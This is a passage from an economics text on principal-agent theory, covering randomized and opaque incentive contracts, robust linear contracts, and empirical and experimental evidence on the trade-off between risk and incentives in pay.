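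This balance has two costs. The toss itself is risky, and the agent's pay also depends on one noisy measure instead of two, so errors of measurement cannot offset each other. Suppose λ = 1.2, r = 4, the two errors are independent with a variance of 0.02, and the lower of the two efforts counts three times as much for the principal as the higher. The table compares a coin toss with β = 0.8 to the best menu that lets each agent choose one task to be paid for:

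| Scheme | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Risk premium | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses the task | 0.23 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| Coin toss | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.027 | 0.061 |

The risk premium is about twelve times as large with the coin toss, but the principal's payoff doubles. A transparent menu that gets one type to work on both tasks would give her at most about 0.046.

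Opacity does not make the principal better off overall if she knows which task the agent finds easier, or if he is so close to risk-neutral that he ignores one task anyway. The same is true if balance between the tasks matters less to her than their difference in difficulty matters to him. Opacity works best when this difference is small. Even a slight private preference between the tasks causes a sudden drop in the principal's payoff under transparent contracts, but with a coin toss she can get almost as much as if she knew the agent's type.

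She does not have to commit to a fair coin, because the result is the same if she chooses the probabilities while the agent works. If she chooses between the two formulas only after seeing his performance, he divides his effort still more evenly, because he expects her to pick the cheaper one, which rewards the task he neglected.

The restriction to linear pay is essential. After performance of x₁ and x₂, the principal could replace the toss with its certainty equivalent:

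−(1/r) ln[(e^(−rβx₁) + e^(−rβx₂))/2]

This sure payment gives both types the same incentives and costs her less on average. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such contracts too complicated to describe and understand. The argument for the coin toss is therefore that it is a simpler substitute.

Risk aversion makes opacity useful in this model, but in others it only makes opacity less valuable. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) gives the example of a firm with two equally large divisions, in which a bonus of a given size costs the firm four times as much in one division as in the other. If the firm announces the best bonus for each division separately, it earns 0.58 per employee. If it says only that half of all successful employees will get 2 and the other half 1/4, everyone works equally hard. It then pays the large bonuses in the division where bonuses cost it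 less, and earns 0.60. This works only if employees don't work out that their bonus depends on their division. The firm also has to compensate employees for the uncertainty, and Haupt and Hitzig show that the value of opacity falls to zero as risk aversion increases.

### Protection against unknown actions

A principal may also not know everything the agent can do. In Gabriel Carroll's 2015 model, she knows some of the agent's actions but considers any others possible. She judges a contract by its guarantee, the lowest average profit it could give her across all possible unknown actions. Both parties are risk-neutral, limited liability applies, and pay depends on output. Carroll proved that the best sure contract is linear, giving the agent a fixed share of output.

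Suppose the principal knows of one action, which produces 4 on average and costs the agent 1. If his share is α, this action gives him 4α − 1. He would switch to an unknown action only if it gave him at least as much, so its average output must be at least (4α − 1)/α. The principal therefore keeps at least

(1 − α)(4 − 1/α)

This is highest at α = 1/2, where it equals 1. In the worst case, the agent has a costless action that produces just over 2.

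Kambhampati (2022) shows in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that the principal can raise her guarantee by tossing a coin between this contract and one with a slightly smaller share, say 0.4. If she offered the 0.4 share for certain, the worst case would be a costless action that produces 1.5. But an agent who also has the costless action that produces 2 will choose it under either share. The worst case under the coin toss is therefore still an output of 2, of which she keeps 1 or 1.2, so her guarantee rises to 1.1.

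Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, and Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best random contract. It is still linear, but the principal draws the agent's share at random between 0 and some maximum α*. The probability that the share is at most α is

G(α) = ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*)

Let U₀(α) be the most an agent with a share of α can get from the known actions. The principal chooses α* to maximise U₀(α)/[−ln(1 − α)], and this maximum is her guarantee.

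To prove that the principal gets at least this much, let e(α) be average output when the agent's share is α. A small increase in his share raises his utility at the rate e(α), and with a share of 0 he cannot get more than 0. His utility at α* is therefore at most the area under e(α) from 0 to α*. It must also be at least U₀(α*), so the area is at least U₀(α*). When the draw is α, the principal keeps (1 − α)e(α) on average. The density of G is proportional to 1/(1 − α), so the factors of 1 − α cancel. Her average profit is the same area divided by −ln(1 − α*), so it is at least U₀(α*)/[−ln(1 − α*)].

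For a known action that produces 4, the guarantees are:

| Cost of known action | Best sure share | Guarantee with sure share | Maximum random share | Guarantee with random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

As the cost approaches 4, the ratio of the two guarantees grows without limit. The agent sometimes gets a larger share than under the best sure contract. In the first row, this happens in about 28% of draws.

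The random draw helps the principal because one set of unknown actions cannot be the worst possible for every share. This result does not depend on concave utility. The agent sees his share before he acts, so he never chooses an action under a random contract. If the principal kept the draw secret until after he acted, she would gain nothing from it, because a risk-neutral agent would treat the random share as its average. Kambhampati shows that, under similar conditions, a random choice between two contracts also helps when the agent is risk-averse.

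The result depends on the unknown actions being fixed before the share is drawn. Peng and Tang point out that randomising would be useless if the worst case could depend on the draw. Assuming such dependence would be odd if the unknown actions are, for example, production methods that exist whatever contract the principal offers. But the guarantee is for the worst case, and a sufficiently pessimistic principal might not believe that randomising protects her.

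Limited liability is also essential. Without it, the principal in the first row could rent the whole business to the agent for 3, which is the entire surplus from the known action. She would then get 3 whatever other actions he can take, and no random contract could guarantee her more.

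## What observed pay and experiments show

Economists have tested two predictions of this theory. One is that a firm ties pay less closely to performance when performance is a noisier measure of effort. The other is that people with riskier pay earn more on average, because they want a risk premium.

The claim about noise comes from a linear model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The agent gets a fixed sum plus a share α of output. Output is his effort e plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². Effort costs him ke²/2 in money, and his utility is exponential with absolute risk aversion r. He then chooses e = α/k, and his pay carries a risk premium of ½rα²σ². If the principal sets the fixed sum so that he is just willing to accept, she keeps

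α/k − α²/(2k) − ½rα²σ²

which is largest at

α = 1/(1 + rkσ²)

For r = k = 1, this gives:

| Variance of noise | Agent's share | Risk premium | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

More noise always lowers the agent's share, but it can raise or lower the risk premium. Here it also lowers average pay, because the agent works less. Researchers testing for a premium therefore have to measure the risk in pay rather than the firm's risk.

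The result that noisier measures go with weaker incentives depends on linear pay and on effort that varies smoothly. In the running example, the principal widens the gap between the two payments as the signal gets worse, and then stops trying to induce action 2. So agents could have concave utility even if noisy measures did not go with weaker incentives.

### Executives, farmers and franchisees

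Aggarwal and Samwick (1998), in *The Other Side of the Tradeoff*, found the predicted pattern among executives. They used data on the five best-paid executives at each of the 1,500 largest listed companies in the US from 1993 to 1996. The table shows how much a chief executive's wealth rose when the firm's value rose by $1,000, including gains on shares and options the executive already owned:

| Volatility of the firm's value | Gain per $1,000 |
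|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $30.5 |
| Second fifth | $21.2 |
| Middle fifth | $14.8 |
| Fourth fifth | $8.3 |
| Highest fifth | $2.4 |

Ignoring volatility lowered the estimate for a typical chief executive from $14.52 to $3.47. The lower figure is close to the $3.25 that Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy found in 1990 and considered too small to provide much incentive.

The main weakness of this evidence is that firm size may explain part of the pattern. A large firm's value moves by more dollars than a small firm's, and few people can afford a large stake in a large firm. When Aggarwal and Samwick measured returns in percentages, the effect for chief executives had the same sign but was not statistically significant.

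Holmström's theorem implies that firms should use informative signals when they set pay. If a whole industry does well, good results are weaker evidence of a chief executive's effort, so the firm should pay less for them. Aggarwal and Samwick found little evidence that firms do this.

Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, counted how many studies of three occupations had found a statistically significant relationship between risk and incentives:

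| Occupation | Weaker incentives with more risk | No clear relationship | Stronger incentives with more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchisees | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A sharecropper farms someone else's land and keeps part of the crop. A franchisee's income depends heavily on how the branch does, while the manager of a company-owned branch has weaker incentives. In both occupations, the theory's prediction fails or is even the opposite of what is observed.

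Such a count gives the same weight to strong and weak studies. The least risk-averse farmers may also choose both riskier crops and larger shares. Prendergast notes that Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini allowed for this kind of matching and found that wealthier farmers, who can bear more risk, were more likely to rent the land and keep the whole crop, which fits the theory.

Prendergast's own explanation is that uncertainty changes who makes the decisions. In one example, a construction company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells its manager there what to do and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows much less about Armenia, so it leaves decisions to the local manager and ties pay to the project's profit.

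For example, suppose there are two possible tasks, whose values are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ. Only the agent knows the values. If the firm chooses the task, it gets the mean on average. If it pays for output, the agent chooses the better task, which is worth about 0.56σ more on average. If measuring output costs the firm 1 more than measuring effort, the firm should pay for output once σ exceeds about 1.8, apart from a small correction for the agent's own preference between the tasks.

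Prendergast assumes a risk-neutral agent to isolate this effect. With a risk-averse agent, the benefit of delegation and the cost of risk would have opposite effects, which could explain the mixed results. The benefit can also disappear if output is easier to misreport in uncertain places, for example if a manager in Armenia can doctor the accounts.

### Changing the noise in a laboratory

Researchers can vary the noise directly in a laboratory. Corgnet and Hernán-González (2019), in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, created a small workplace with principals and agents. When output was a noisier measure of effort, principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the theory predicts. *Against the Odds!* (Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cut in the piece rate was only 8.1%.

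Corgnet and Hernán-González found that agents produced substantially more in the noisy setting, even though their incentives were weaker. The theory did not predict this increase. One possible reason for it is that people work harder to make up for losses they might suffer through bad luck.

Corgnet and colleagues describe two other experiments. In 2020, Chowdhury and Karakostas found a 12.7% cut in the piece rate, where the theory predicted a cut of one third. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found that agents did not ask for lower piece rates when output was risky. Noise therefore seems to weaken incentives in some settings, but by less than the standard model implies.

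### How much extra do people get for risky pay?

Gayle and Miller (2009), in *Has Moral Hazard Become a More Important Factor in Managerial Compensation?*, estimated the risk premium in executives' pay. They studied US firms in three industries in 1944–1978 and 1993–2003. They assumed that shareholders offered the best possible contracts, and worked out which level of risk aversion and which temptation to shirk would best explain the pay they observed. They then calculated how much less shareholders would pay if they could see what managers did. For chief executives, the average annual savings in millions of 2000 dollars were:

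| Industry | 1944–1978 | 1993–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 0.50 | 10.35 |
| Chemicals | 0.49 | 2.97 |
| Electronics | 0.28 | 4.87 |

The standard deviation is larger than the average in every case, and for electronics in the later period it is about $17 million.

Gayle and Miller attribute the increase mainly to the growth of firms, because managers' interests differ more from shareholders' in larger firms. Executives did not become more risk-averse between the two periods. Even the largest premium in the table is small compared with what firms would lose by paying a flat salary, which Gayle and Miller estimate at $160 million to $231 million a year in the later period.

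The estimates depend on the assumption that contracts are optimal. Managers also earn no rent in the model, so any pay above the flat wage counts as a risk premium. If firms cannot punish managers enough, part of that pay is rent.

Albuquerque, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), in *How Large Is the Pay Premium from Executive Incentive Compensation?*, used the terms of US chief executives' contracts instead. A contract might pay no bonus below a certain level of sales, a bonus equal to the salary at that level, and up to four times the salary for higher sales. They simulated many possible results for each contract, calculated how much total pay would vary, and compared that variation with what the executive earned.

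*How Large Is the Pay Premium From Executive Incentive Compensation?* reports in its 2023 revision that a one-standard-deviation increase in the uncertainty of pay is associated with a premium worth 15% of total pay. Another version gives 13.5%. The paper also reports some evidence that chief executives are more likely to leave if their premium is unusually low.

But riskier pay can come with higher average pay even without risk aversion. When p rises from 1/4 to 3/8 in the running example, a risk-neutral agent's pay changes from 4 or 0 to 8 or 0. The pay is riskier and its average doubles, but the increase is a rent. Albuquerque and colleagues tried to separate compensation for risk from rent by comparing executives who appeared more and less risk-averse. The premium was higher for those who appeared more risk-averse, so it is probably not all rent.

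The size of the premium implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 1. This coefficient is absolute risk aversion multiplied by the amount of money at which it applies, and it equals 1/2 for v(z) = √z and 1 for logarithmic utility. Other researchers had assumed values of 2 or 3 for chief executives, and a value of 3 would make pay more than sixteen times as sensitive to its variance as Albuquerque and colleagues found. They conclude that the standard model does not explain executive pay well. Alternatively, people who don't mind risk may be more likely to become chief executives.

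Corgnet and colleagues asked 237 students in France how much fixed pay they would need to accept a risky contract instead of a certain €10. In one case, the risky contract added either €2.80 or €7.00 to the fixed pay, with equal probability. The risky part averages €4.90, so a risk-neutral person would need €5.10 in fixed pay, and anyone who asked for more wanted a risk premium.

The students made 30 such choices, with different probabilities, shares of output and amounts of risk. For every combination of probability and share, they wanted more fixed pay on average when the risk was larger. The software chose their effort, so the experiment tested whether people want compensation for risk, but not whether risk makes them work less.

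### Does expected utility describe these choices?

Of the choices with the smaller risk, half showed risk aversion, but in 30% students accepted a contract that paid less than €10 on average when they could have had €10 for certain. By Jensen's inequality, a person with concave expected utility would never do this.

Convex utility cannot explain all of these choices either. In 60% of the cases where students accepted the smaller risk for less than its fair price, they wanted more fixed pay when the risk increased, whereas a person with convex utility would want less.

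Corgnet and colleagues explain this with rank-dependent utility, in which a person uses a distorted probability w(q) for the better of two payments:

w(q)v(t_H) + [1 − w(q)]v(t_L)

Suppose someone treats a 10% chance of the better payment as if it were 15%. If the gamble is small, v is almost a straight line over the range of payments, so the distortion makes the gamble attractive. As the gamble grows, the curvature of v matters more and eventually outweighs the distortion.

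This model fit 68% of the students best, after a penalty for its extra parameters. Expected utility fit 28% best, and a model based on the mean, variance and skewness of pay fit 5% best. About 91% of the students overweighted a probability of 10%, but only 39% overweighted a probability of 50%, and 19% overweighted a probability of 75%.

A comparison with executives raises another problem for expected utility. When Corgnet and colleagues fit an exponential utility function to the students' choices, absolute risk aversion was about 0.38 per euro. Someone with that utility function would refuse any coin toss that could lose him €2, however much he could win. Gayle and Miller's estimate for executives is about 0.5 per million dollars, which implies that an executive would pay about $240,000 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $1 million.

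Measured per unit of money, the students are about 750,000 times as risk-averse as the executives. Richer people usually mind a given gamble less, but if both groups had the same relative risk aversion, the executives would have to be 750,000 times as rich to explain the gap. More likely, people judge a small gamble by itself instead of adding it to everything they own. Estimates of risk aversion from small gambles are therefore a poor guide to the premium a firm must pay its managers for bearing risk.

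Random pay can also be a stronger incentive when workers overweight small probabilities. Suppose a worker gets either 10 cents per task for certain, or a 10% chance of being paid €1 for every task and otherwise nothing. Both cost the employer the same on average. After n tasks, an extra task adds about 0.1v′(0.1n) to the worker's utility with certain pay and 0.1v′(n) with the lottery. Because v is concave, v′(n) is smaller, so the lottery should make him work less. But if he treats the 10% chance as 15% and v is almost linear, he values the lottery at about 15 cents per task and works more.

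*Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities* (González-Jiménez, 2024) reports an experiment that tested this idea. Contracts that paid out with a small probability led to higher performance than contracts that cost the same but had less risk or none. This result contradicts concave expected utility in cases like the one above. It does not show that workers would choose such a contract, since someone can work harder for a prize and still prefer a job with certain pay.

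### Why contracts rarely include a lottery

With additive, concave utility and pay in money, a lottery drawn after the agent acts only raises the principal's costs, so the absence of lotteries from most contracts is unsurprising. It is harder to explain why they are also rare where they could help, such as when clients differ in risk aversion. Arnott and Stiglitz knew of no explicitly random contracts in competitive insurance markets. They accepted that the necessary conditions might never hold, but also suggested six other reasons, which they did not test.

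Insurers may not have discovered the advantages of lotteries, and clients may not want policies they don't understand. Complicated contracts are also expensive to write and enforce. These reasons are less convincing for executive pay, because the average firm in Albuquerque and colleagues' sample uses 4.5 performance measures in a pay package, and a coin toss would be simpler than most of those measures.

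The agent might also insure himself against the lottery. In the earlier example, pay of t gives the agent t − 1 if he works and √t if he shirks. A coin toss between 4 and nothing makes him willing to work. But if he can exchange it for a certain 2, he gets 1 from working and 1.41 from shirking, so he shirks. An insurer could safely offer this exchange, because the agent's effort does not affect the coin. Insuring him against bad performance would be much riskier, because the insurance would give him less reason to work.

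Acharya and Bisin (2009) report that boards rarely restrict hedging by managers, and that managers hedge to some extent. Their evidence concerns the financial risks that managers face, not a lottery in their contracts.

Fairness may matter too. Arnott and Stiglitz point out that Americans commonly regarded a lottery as a fair way to draft soldiers, but people may object if a coin toss gives two equally good workers different pay. Corgnet and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether they would, because each student chose only for themselves.

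Another of the six reasons is that people may not maximise expected utility. The experiments support this, but the way people depart from expected utility does not explain why lotteries are rare. If most people overweight small probabilities, employers should be able to attract them easily with large, unlikely prizes. Lotteries with a 50% or 75% chance of winning would be less popular, because most of the students underweighted those probabilities.

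Finally, people may not trust that the draw is fair. To check that an insurer is honest, a client would have to know which policies all the other clients got. Even if the proportions were right, the insurer could give the best policies to friends or to people who paid bribes. Participants in an experiment have less reason to suspect cheating, so they may accept a lottery that they would refuse from an employer.

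Firms might also create random contracts without writing a lottery into any of them. Arnott and Stiglitz imagine a market where each client must buy all his insurance from one company. Some companies lose money on cancer insurance and make it back on car insurance, and others do the opposite. Which mix a client gets then depends partly on chance.
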